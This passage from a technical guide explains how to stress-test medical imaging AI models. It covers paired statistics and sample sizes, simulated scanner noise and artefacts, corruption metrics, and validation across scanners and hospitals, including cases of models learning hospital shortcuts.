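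Pairing makes the test much more precise. If the 180 and the 170 had come from two separate groups of 200 patients, the interval would have been about ± 6.5 points. Comparisons between hospitals usually can't use pairing, because few patients have the same scan at both, so testers have to match the groups of patients as well as they can.

Now suppose the model misses 6 cancers it previously detected and detects 6 it previously missed. The net loss in sensitivity is zero, with an interval of about ± 3.4 points, so the model passes. But 12 of the 200 patients got a different answer because of a change unrelated to their disease. These changes cancel out in the overall sensitivity, so a specification may also need to limit the share of diagnoses that change in either direction.

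The Wald interval is unreliable in small samples and fails when no answers change. If a model gives the same answers for all of 20 cancers, the formula returns a loss of zero and an interval of zero width, although a true loss rate of up to about 14% could plausibly produce that result. One of several alternatives that Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel describe adds half a case to each cell of the table before calculating. It gives 0.8 to 9.1 for the first example, so the choice of method hardly matters with 200 cancers. The choice can matter when a result is near the limit, so the plan should name the method too. When *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* reanalysed antibiotic trials, 170 of 216 comparisons met their margin with the Wald interval and 165 did with two of the stricter methods.

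### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Many studies test whether a loss differs from zero and treat a non-significant result as a sign that the model is robust. For paired results, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that changed. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version. When 14 cases are lost and 4 gained, it gives p = 0.019, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

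In the same kind of test on 40 cancers, with 3 lost and 1 gained, the net loss is again 5 points, but p is now 0.38. The model is no more robust than before, and the interval runs from a gain of 4.7 points to a loss of 14.7. A developer could therefore get the reassuring result by testing fewer patients.

| Cancers | Lost | Gained | Net loss (95% interval), in points | Significantly different from zero? | Within 5 points? |
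|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 4 | 5.0 (0.9 to 9.1) | Yes | Not shown |
| 200 | 6 | 6 | 0.0 (−3.4 to 3.4) | No | Yes |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 5.0 (−4.7 to 14.7) | No | Not shown |
| 20,000 | 500 | 400 | 0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) | Yes | Yes |

A result can be statistically significant or not, and it can meet the pass mark or not. All four combinations occur, so a significance test can't replace the pass mark. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. Of these, 59 claimed equivalence after a non-significant test, and only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

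### How many cases to test

The width of a confidence interval typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, explain, so halving it takes four times as many. For a paired test, a standard approximation for the number of cancers that gives an acceptable model an 80% chance of passing is

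$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(\psi - \theta^2)}{(m - \theta)^2}$$

where m is the margin, θ the true net loss and ψ the share of cancers for which the result changes. If 6% change, the margin is 5 points and there is no true loss, the test needs about 190 cancers. With a true loss of 2 points it needs about 520. Testers have to guess ψ and θ, ideally from a pilot on other cases.

These numbers count cancers, so a study needs more patients than that when only some of them have cancer. The single-view mammography study needed 112 cancers and expected 30% of patients to have one, so it planned for 373 patients. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a trial of software that detects brain aneurysms, needed 694 patients with aneurysms, which at a prevalence of 12% meant 5,784 patients in all. A developer with an archive can select known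 cancers and avoid most of the extra recruitment, but still needs enough healthy patients to test specificity. Each patient group with its own pass mark also needs its own full sample.

Typical test sets are too small to measure small drops in performance precisely. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined the classification and segmentation papers at a leading 2023 conference and found a median of 500 test images for classification and 62 for segmentation. If one image in ten shows cancer, only 50 of those 500 images do. For segmentation, the tester can subtract each patient's Dice score on the perturbed image from the score on the clean image, then average the differences. With 62 patients, an average drop of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08 between patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.04, so the true drop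 might be negligible or twice what the test found.

### Testing many conditions at once

The more conditions a stress test includes, the more likely it is that at least one will show a significant effect by chance. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) used five perturbations at six severity levels, or 30 conditions per model, and *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 40 types of perturbation. If none of 30 conditions truly harmed a model, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Tests that reuse the same images aren't independent, which usually lowers the chance, but it remains well above 5%.

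The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which the breast-screening study used, keeps the chance of any false positive across all 30 tests at 5% or below. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Chance can also exaggerate the worst result. With 200 cancers per condition, 6% of results changing and no true net loss anywhere, the worst of 30 independent conditions would still show an average loss of about 3.5 percentage points. Testers should repeat a surprising result on new cases before trying to explain it.

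Requiring the model to pass in every condition has the opposite problem, because it can make a good model likely to fail. A good model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent conditions has only a 33% chance of passing all five, and almost no chance of passing 30. The rule doesn't make a bad model more likely to pass, since that model must still pass the condition it handles badly. The practical answer is to choose a few conditions from the inventory for the pass mark, test them with enough cases, and report the rest as exploratory.

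## Testing with noise, blur and artefacts

Stress tests with degraded images are cheap because the tester can reuse images with known answers instead of recruiting new patients. The method comes from general computer vision. Some medical benchmarks use scoring measures from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that adds noise, blur and other faults to everyday photographs.

### Running the test

A typical test has five steps:

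1. Choose perturbations that suit the type of image. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, drew up a list for each of 12 public data sets. Tissue slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, for example, and skin images get the black corners that a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) leaves.
2. Set the severity levels, usually five. For brightness, level 1 might multiply every pixel by 1.1 and level 5 by 1.9.
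3. Apply every perturbation at every level to the same fixed test set, and save the random seeds so that others can recreate the images. If a perturbation moves the anatomy, as rotation does, the expert's outline has to move with it.
4. Run the unchanged model on every copy, at the operating threshold that the clinic will use.
5. Record the results for each perturbation and level separately before averaging anything.

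In step 3, the tester should degrade the image before the model's own software crops and resizes it. If that software shrinks an image from 2,048 to 512 pixels across by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, it cuts independent pixel noise to a quarter. Noise added after the resizing would therefore be four times as strong in the model's input as the same noise from a scanner.

### Matching the noise to the scanner

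The simplest perturbation is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount from a bell curve to each pixel. Real images rarely degrade in exactly that way. *An Efficient Cross-Modal Interaction and Dynamic Fusion Network*, which tests a breast ultrasound model with Gaussian noise, cautions that it can't substitute for the real noise and artefacts of ultrasound. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMedSAM*, matched the perturbations to the type of image, and Cui and colleagues designed 28 of their 40 perturbations for particular types. The main ones for three common types of scan are:

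| Scan | Degradation | Cause | How to imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | Rician noise | Random noise in the received signal | Add noise to both parts of the signal, then take the magnitude |
| MRI | Ghosting | The patient moves during the scan | Mix in frequency data from a shifted copy of the image |
| MRI | Bias field | The coils are more sensitive in some places than others | Multiply by a smooth pattern, say from 0.8 to 1.2 |
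| CT | Photon noise | Few X-rays reach the detector | Add noise to the raw projections, then reconstruct |
| CT | Metal streaks | An implant blocks the X-rays | Insert metal into the projections, then reconstruct |
| Ultrasound | Speckle | Echoes from tiny structures interfere | Multiply each pixel by a random factor |

An MRI scanner measures a signal with two components, and each component has Gaussian noise. The usual image shows only the magnitude of the signal. If A is the true signal and n₁ and n₂ are the noise in the two components, the image shows

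$$M = \sqrt{(A+n_1)^2 + n_2^2}$$

and M follows what statisticians call a Rician distribution. A magnitude can't be negative, so noise makes dark areas brighter on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, an area with no signal averages about 12.5, while an area with a true signal of 100 averages about 100.5. Gaussian noise added to the finished image would leave both averages unchanged, so the test would miss this loss of contrast in the darkest areas. The formula is exact for a single receiver coil, and scanners that combine several coils depart from it somewhat.

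In CT, most of the noise comes from counting a limited number of X-ray photons. If a detector receives N photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of √N, so the relative noise is 1/√N. Cutting the dose to a quarter therefore roughly doubles the noise, for example from 1% with 10,000 photons to 2% with 2,500. This noise enters before the computer reconstructs the image and is worst where the body blocks most of the beam, such as across the shoulders, so real low-dose scans often have streaks. Li and colleagues apply Poisson noise (the kind that comes from counting) to the finished image, which gives a fine grain without the streaks.

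*A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features* describes speckle in ultrasound as multiplicative. If I is a pixel's brightness and n is random noise, the new brightness is I(1 + n). When n has a standard deviation of 0.1, a pixel at 200 varies by about 20 and a pixel at 20 by about 2. The simulation is approximate because ultrasound machines compress the brightness range before displaying an image, which makes the speckle in stored images closer to additive, and because the "clean" images already contain speckle.

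Motion also looks different in each type of scan. In an X-ray, it blurs the edges. An MRI scanner collects an image's frequencies over several minutes, so movement leaves faint repeated copies of the anatomy across the picture. A motion-blur filter designed for photographs won't reproduce these copies. Even with a faithful simulation, testers have to check separately whether its results predict losses in performance on real scans.

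### Setting the severity levels

A brightness multiplier of 1.5 and a blur 5 pixels wide have no common unit, so "level 3" can mean something mild for one perturbation and drastic for another. Cui and colleagues tried to even this out with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares the degraded image y with the original x in small windows:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

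Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is the variance, σ with both subscripts is the covariance between the two images, and the small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The SSIM is averaged over all windows and equals 1 for identical images. Level 1 covers values from 0.90 to 0.98, and each further level is about 0.1 lower, down to 0.50 to 0.59 at level 5. A program adjusts the strength of each perturbation until the SSIM falls in the right band. Some perturbations never reach the lowest band, so levels 1 and 5 may not include the same perturbations.

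SSIM gives every part of the image the same weight, so perturbations with equal SSIM can differ in clinical difficulty. In a chest X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a lung nodule 20 pixels wide covers 0.03% of the image. A perturbation that erased only the nodule would keep the SSIM above 0.99, which is too high even for level 1. Shifting the whole image by a few pixels can lower the SSIM far more, although a radiologist would hardly notice. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, some perturbations also reduced model performance much more than others matched for SSIM.

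Physical units are easier to interpret where they exist. A radiographer understands "a quarter of the usual dose", and a hospital can compare it with its own protocols. For artefacts without a physical unit, the tester can ask radiologists to compare degraded images with poor scans from the hospital's archive and choose the level of degradation that looks most similar.

### Mean drop and corruption error

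The easiest summary to interpret is the mean drop. For a metric M, a set P of perturbations and a severity level s, Cui and colleagues define it as

$$\Delta^{(s)} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(M_{\text{clean}} - M^{(p,s)}\right)$$

which is the average number of points that the model loses at that level.

The corruption error from ImageNet-C instead compares the model with AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that serves as a fixed reference. For a model f and one type of corruption c,

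$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where E is the error rate at each level. The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much performance falls. Suppose a model's error is 10% on clean images and 12, 15, 20, 28 and 35% at five levels of blur, and AlexNet's is 20% on clean images and 25, 30, 35, 45 and 55% with blur. The corruption error is 110/190, or 0.58. The relative corruption error is (110 − 50)/(190 − 100), or 0.67. The mean drop over the five levels is 12 points.

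Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to stop the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it can also distort the result. Di Salvo and colleagues used this score with balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight however rare it is. They report both errors as percentages of AlexNet's. These are the averages over their 12 data sets, with the points lost worked out from the two accuracy columns:

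| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, degraded | Points lost | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

VGG16 loses fewer points than AlexNet but has a worse relative error. This can happen because the benchmark divides a model's loss by AlexNet's for each corruption and then averages the ratios. If AlexNet loses 1 point under a mild corruption and VGG16 loses 3, the ratio is 300%, although neither loss matters much. For a clinical claim, the points lost are more useful than the ratio, because a hospital has no reason to care how a model compares with AlexNet.

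### How a steady AUC can hide missed cancers

Here are invented scores for five patients with cancer and five without, at an operating threshold of 0.50. Blur lowers every score by 0.20.

| | Clean images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with cancer | 0.90, 0.80, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.25 |
| Scores without cancer | 0.55, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
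| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 80% | 100% |

Pairing each patient who has cancer with each patient who doesn't gives 25 pairs. In 24 of them, the patient with cancer has the higher score both before and after the blur, so the AUC doesn't change. But after the blur the model misses three of the five cancers instead of one. A lower threshold would restore the old results on blurred images, but the clinic would have to know which images were blurred.

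Islam and colleagues saw this pattern in real models. They raised and lowered the contrast, brightness, gamma (which mostly alters the mid-greys) and sharpness of chest X-rays and skin images, and also blurred them. In most cases, the AUC held steady in every type of network they tested, but the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold shifted. The size of the effect varied by finding, so a chest X-ray model needs separate results for each finding it reports.

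A 2026 experiment on 780 public breast ultrasound images shows why specificity needs its own limit. The researchers added Gaussian, Poisson and speckle noise at three levels. A small custom network lost about 26 points of accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise. Under severe noise it sometimes found more of the malignant lesions, but only because it was calling more lesions malignant, including benign ones. Inception V3, a larger pretrained network, made the more dangerous error of calling more malignant lesions benign as the noise increased. The clean scores may be too high, because the researchers also fed in the lesion outlines as separate images and didn't keep related images together when they split the data.

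### From skin photographs to large medical models

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, an early stress test of medical models, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The networks performed about as well as dermatologists on standard measures. The researchers then rotated and flipped the test images and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set.

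The predicted probability of melanoma barely changed, by a median of 0.014, but some lesions were close to the threshold. In one set of 101 lesions from a teledermatology service, 16 crossed it. A lesion counted as inconsistent if any one of the changes altered its result, so testing more changes would have found more inconsistent lesions. Unaltered photographs also gave inconsistent results for 24 of the 79 lesions in that service that had several photographs from the same visit.

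A test of a bone-age model shows why it matters whether the changes made to images are realistic. The model, from the company 16Bit, had won a 2017 contest for estimating a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), a radiology news report on an early version of the test, reports that turning the images upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months. Adding a left or right marker made no significant difference. When a company representative asked how often such changes occur in practice, the presenter conceded that some were extreme but said that rotated images are not uncommon and that milder changes also caused errors.

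In the full study, *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), Santomartino, Putman and colleagues count an error as clinically significant if it changes whether a child's development is classed as normal, delayed or advanced. The limits are two standard deviations from the child's actual age. Many of the image changes increased the share of such errors. Software can easily detect and correct an upside-down hand, though, so that result mainly supports checking images before the model reads them. Errors after a modest change in contrast would worry a hospital more, because nobody would notice anything wrong with the image.

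Islam et al. and Di Salvo et al. both found that transformers (such as the ViT in the table above) were more robust than older convolutional networks. But when Islam et al. trained a transformer without pretraining it on everyday photographs, it was much less robust, so the pretraining may matter more than the design.

By 2026, researchers were testing much larger models. Cui and colleagues tested two medical segmentation models and five models that take images and text. They scored the segmentation models by intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Models with all their weights retrained lost 0.025 on average. Models adapted with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, lost 0.048, so saving compute this way can make a model less robust.

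Nine of the 15 perturbations that did most damage to segmentation were specific to one type of image, and Cui and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks may underestimate the risks. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the segmentation tests used only 19 types of perturbation and the top 15 includes all but four of them. The results by data set are more informative. For one of the models, MedSAM with all its weights retrained, the specific perturbations did more damage than general ones on three data sets and less on the other two (brain MRI and endoscopy), so testers need both kinds.

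Among models that take both images and text, robustness also depended on the task. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 3.1 points when it answered questions about perturbed images. But after LoRA training to draw a box around a named structure, its accuracy on that task fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on perturbed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that newer versions have since replaced, had the best score for questions about clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points when the images were perturbed. Captions hardly changed according to BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a caption shares with a reference. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a caption that says "fracture" and one that says "no fracture" can otherwise share every word.

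### Ways the results can mislead

A model can do well on a stress test because its developers trained it on the same perturbations. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) reports an average error of 5.6 months for a bone-age model and concludes that the model performs robustly under stress. However, the same software produced the "computational stress test" and altered the training images. The model coped with the kinds of variation it had trained on, but it could still fail on other kinds of image fault.

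Di Salvo and colleagues measured how much this overlap can matter. Training on their own corruptions raised the AUC on degraded images by 9.2 points on average. When they tested on whole families of corruption kept out of training, the gain fell to 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 points from a generic method that alters images at random. Training on expected artefacts is still good practice, but the test needs to include some that the model hasn't seen. Familiar artefacts need testing too, because Young and colleagues had used the same kinds of change in training and their networks still failed.

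A model can even do better on degraded images than on clean ones. Li and colleagues trained and tested RobustMedSAM, a segmentation model, on the same 12 types of corruption. Its Dice score was 0.719 on degraded images and 0.620 on clean ones, probably because the training rewarded accurate outlines only on the degraded copies. The model would pass any test that only limits how far the score may fall on degraded images, even though its outlines are worse on clean ones. SAM, the general-purpose model it builds on, scored 0.621 on clean images and 0.613 on degraded ones. Since the corruptions lowered SAM's score by less than 0.01, most of RobustMedSAM's 0.106 lead over SAM on degraded images can't come from undoing their effects.

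Training on the noise used in the test can also raise accuracy while lowering sensitivity. In the breast ultrasound experiment, it raised the custom network's accuracy under severe Gaussian noise from about 46% to 72%, but both networks found fewer of the malignant lesions.

Some tests are too mild to reveal much. *A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features* reports that its breast-lesion detector lost at most 1.47% of its score under a blur with a 7-pixel filter. The detector may be robust, or the filter may be too weak to hide anything in those images. Running an ordinary model through the same test can help show which. If that model also loses little, the tester should make the test more severe, at least until it matches the hospital's worst scans.

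A perturbation that is too severe destroys the sign that the model is supposed to find. For example, the calcium deposits that can indicate breast cancer may be only a few pixels wide, and strong blur removes them. The image is still labelled "cancer" but no longer contains the evidence, so the right response would be to ask for a new scan. Scores at such levels can even appear to improve. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), which tests how well models match chest X-rays to their reports, notes that some models kept more of their performance on clean images at certain blur levels, and calls this spurious, not a sign of robustness.

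Having radiologists read a sample of the degraded images helps to show whether a model does worse because the images have lost information or because it handles the degradation poorly. Suppose radiologists find 95 of 100 cancers on clean images and 60 at level 5, while the model falls from 90 to 58. Most of the model's decline is then due to information lost from the images. If the radiologists still find 93, the decline is due to a weakness in the model. Radiologists have outperformed models on noisy breast ultrasound images, so testers shouldn't assume that an image too noisy for the model is too noisy for a person.

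The mean drop can hide a severe failure on a single artefact. If 11 perturbations each lower a model's sensitivity by 1 point and metal streaks lower it by 40, the mean drop is 4.25 points, which is within a 5-point limit.

### What probabilistic robustness adds

A test with five severity levels shows what happens at five fixed strengths. Zhang and colleagues draw their random alterations from a whole range instead. For an image x with the correct label y, a model f and a random alteration δ no larger than γ, they define probabilistic robustness as

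$$R(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \Pr(\cdot \mid x),\ \|\delta\| \le \gamma}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\right]$$

The term in braces equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so R is the probability of a correct answer. A program estimates R by drawing many alterations and counting how often the model is right. If the model is right on 83 of 100 altered copies of an image, the estimate is 0.83, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.90.

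A search for the worst possible alteration can show only that a failure exists. Probabilistic robustness also estimates how common failures are for each image. An average of 0.90 across images could mean that the model is right nine times out of ten on every image, or that it is always right on 90% of images and always wrong on the rest. A repeat scan might well correct an error in the first case but wouldn't help in the second, where the tester should find out what the failing images have in common.

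Zhang and colleagues also tested a larger version of their standard network on the same bowel-tissue images. It was more accurate on clean images and about 6 points better under defocus, but very slightly worse with altered colour saturation. Motion blur was the most damaging perturbation for both networks, and choosing the larger one for its better clean score would have gained only half a point there.

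The probability depends on Pr, the distribution from which the program draws the alterations. If severe blur is rare at the hospital but the program draws it as often as mild blur, the result will be too pessimistic. The tester can take more realistic frequencies from the inventory, but should still report the result for severe blur separately.

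## Testing across scanners, protocols and hospitals

Real images from other machines and hospitals settle the main doubt about artificial blur and noise, which is whether any scanner produces them. But the tester no longer controls what changes. A model that scores lower at a second hospital may be reacting to the scanner, the patients, the share of them who are ill, or the way people there label images. Four designs deal with this problem differently:

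| Design | What changes | What stays the same | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the same person or object on two machines | The scanner or its settings | The anatomy and the correct answer | Extra scans, usually of few people |
| Recalculate real scans for other settings | Only the chosen settings | The patient, the diagnosis and the rest of the image | A physical model, and real scans to check it |
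| Leave one hospital out of training and test on it, for each in turn | Everything that differs between hospitals | The training method | One training run per hospital |
| Test the finished model at new hospitals | Everything that differs between hospitals | The model | New images with reliable labels |

### Scanning the same person or object twice

If the same person has an MRI on two machines on the same day, the disease can't explain a difference in the model's output. But the person may have moved or lain differently, so the tester should also repeat the scan on one machine. If a model's estimate of tumour volume varies by 3% between repeats on one scanner and by 10% between scanners, most of the variation between scanners comes from the change of machine.

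Few studies that scan the same patients more than once are large, because a second CT or mammogram means more radiation and ill patients may not tolerate another half hour in an MRI scanner. A phantom (a manufactured test object) can be scanned on any number of machines. It can show that two scanners produce different images, but it contains no real disease, so it can't show whether a model would miss a cancer on one of them. Human tissue outside the body can contain real disease and can be scanned repeatedly without burdening a patient. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters*, a 2025 protocol, describes a plan to image such breast tissue at several mammography settings and then run published models on the images from each setting.

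Scanners are easier to compare in pathology because a glass slide can pass through several of them unchanged. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses PLISM, a collection of images made this way. The model receives an image of a piece of tissue and has to find its match among 256 candidates made with another scanner or stain. The model has already seen the tissue but not the scanners or stains, so a good score is evidence that it can handle new scanners and stains, but not new tissue.

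### Recalculating an MRI scan for other settings

The contrast of an MRI scan depends on timings that each hospital chooses. Equations describe this effect, so a tester can estimate how a scan would have looked under another hospital's protocol. *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery magnetic resonance* (Posselt, Avci and colleagues, 2024) did this for FLAIR, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid so that the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis stand out.

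They varied two timings. The inversion time (TI) is the wait between inverting the tissue's magnetisation and starting the measurement, and it determines which tissues go dark. The echo time (TE) is the wait before the scanner records the signal, which fades faster in some tissues than in others. A simplified textbook form of the equation is

$$S \propto \rho\left(1 - 2e^{-TI/T_1} + e^{-TR/T_1}\right)e^{-TE/T_2}$$

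where ρ is the density of hydrogen nuclei, TR is the time between repetitions, and T₁ and T₂ describe how fast a tissue's magnetisation recovers and its signal fades. Suppose that T₂ is 80 ms in white matter and 160 ms in a lesion. From the last factor alone, the lesion is 1.7 times as bright as white matter at an echo time of 84 ms and 2.6 times as bright at 150 ms. A network that learned from scans with long echo times may therefore miss lesions on scans with short ones.

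The test had five steps:

1. Take real scans with known settings. Posselt and colleagues used 20 from patients with multiple sclerosis, with an echo time of 140 ms and an inversion time of 2,800 ms.
2. Estimate how much of each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is grey matter, white matter, fluid or lesion, and store the remaining texture, such as noise, separately.
3. Recalculate the signal of each tissue for the new settings, combine the tissues in the same proportions and put the texture back. Seven echo times and seven inversion times gave 49 versions of the data.
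4. Run the unchanged networks on every version. The experts' lesion outlines still apply because the anatomy hasn't moved.
5. Fit a curved surface to the scores.

The score was F1, which has the same formula as Dice but here counts whole lesions, so that both missed lesions and false ones lower it. The surface was a quadratic function,

$$F_1 \approx a + b\,TE + c\,TI + d\,TE^2 + e\,TI^2 + g\,TE \cdot TI$$

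and it fitted the results from two networks closely, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.99. Because F1 changes so smoothly with the settings, a future test could use far fewer than 49 versions. On the original settings, one network scored 0.61 and the other 0.44. Both did worse as the echo time got shorter and the lesions faded into the white matter. With a pass mark of "no more than 0.05 lost", a developer could use the surface to read off roughly which protocols are safe.

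Posselt and colleagues conclude from the fitted coefficients that echo time matters more than inversion time. But the coefficients give the effect per millisecond, and across the protocols they compared, inversion time varies by about 700 ms and echo time by about 66 ms. Multiplying each coefficient by the range of its timing parameter would give a fairer comparison.

To check the simulation, Posselt and colleagues scanned 10 healthy volunteers with five real protocols. The simulated brightness was off by up to 19% in white matter, less in grey matter and more in fluid. Healthy volunteers have no lesions, so the check didn't cover lesion brightness, which matters most for the score. The corners of the grid also combine extreme values that few hospitals would use together. The results are therefore better for finding which setting is risky than for predicting the score at a given hospital.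 A simulation also needs the exact settings of the original scans, and only one of the study's public multiple sclerosis data sets recorded them all.

### Leaving out one hospital, or testing at new ones

With data from five hospitals, a developer can train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each hospital has been the test site once. This gives five estimates of how well the training method transfers to a new hospital, and the spread between them is often more informative than the average. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, describes a handwriting model with a balanced accuracy of about 82% in ordinary testing and between 38% and 65% on languages left out of training.

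Leaving out one of five hospitals at a time tests five models, but developers usually then train a separate final model on data from all five hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues found that models from the same training method can behave differently on new data, so the final model still needs external validation.

Both designs measure the combined effect of everything that differs between the hospitals, so they don't show which difference caused a loss in performance. A hospital considering the product wants to know the combined effect, but it's less helpful to a developer who has to decide what to fix.

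### When a model recognises the hospital

A model can score well by detecting where an image comes from if disease rates differ between sources. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept images from Indiana University's hospitals for external validation. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

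Another network learned to identify the source of an image and was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal markers that show left and right made this easy, but most other parts of an NIH image were also enough to identify its source.

Knowing the hospital is very useful when pneumonia is so much more common at one of them. Imagine a "model" that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and roughly 80% of the others came from NIH. When a score has only two values, the AUC is the average of those two shares, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for this trivial model. Their real network, which they trained on both hospitals, had these results:

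| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (external) | 0.815 |

The network did no better at either of its home hospitals than in Indiana. The pooled figure was inflated, because recognising the hospital helps to rank patients only when the test mixes hospitals. A paper that gave only the first and last rows would therefore report a misleading loss of 0.116 on external validation. Scoring each hospital separately is an easy way to detect the inflation.

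To show that the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients overall in every set, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
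| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. Each external AUC is uncertain by about ±0.09 because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, but the network did worse there with all four unbalanced sets than with the balanced one.

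The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The researchers only later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with black and white reversed.

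A developer can test for a suspected shortcut by reversing its link to disease. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) added a small tag to training images with a lung mass, then tested the model on images in which only the healthy cases had the tag. For CT, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the tag became more closely tied to disease in training. An AUC near zero means that the model ranks almost every healthy image above almost every diseased one. On chest X-rays, the AUC rose when the test images had the same link between tag and disease as the training images, so an ordinary test made the model look better. Smoothing too faint to see had a similar effect to the tag.

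That network was pretrained on everyday photographs. One pretrained on medical images still fell to 0.22 with the tag but only to 0.60 with the smoothing, so the choice of pretraining can matter a good deal. Juodelyte and colleagues designed these small data sets, with artificially strong links, to reveal a weakness, not to estimate how common it is.

### What a drop, or no drop, can mean

Even if a model uses no shortcut, its results can differ between two hospitals for several reasons. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of patients too unwell to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so identical images with similar reports might have had different labels at the two hospitals.

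Stable performance at a new hospital is just as ambiguous as a drop. If a new scanner lowers a model's sensitivity by 6 points, but the patients there have larger tumours that are easier to find, the two effects can cancel out. The model would then look robust, but its sensitivity would fall at a hospital with the same scanner and patients with tumours of typical size. External results can also be better than internal ones, for instance if the training hospital's labels contain many errors and the new hospital's don't.

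Zech and colleagues trained a network only on Mount Sinai images. Its AUC was 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, not a significant difference. But at thresholds chosen to give at least 95% sensitivity, its specificity fell from 43% at Mount Sinai to 9% in Indiana. The 9% is a rough figure because the Indiana test set had only 39 pneumonia images, and the result depends heavily on one or two of them. It may also be too favourable, because the researchers chose a new threshold for each test set, which a hospital can't do without labelled cases of its own.

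### Matching and reweighting

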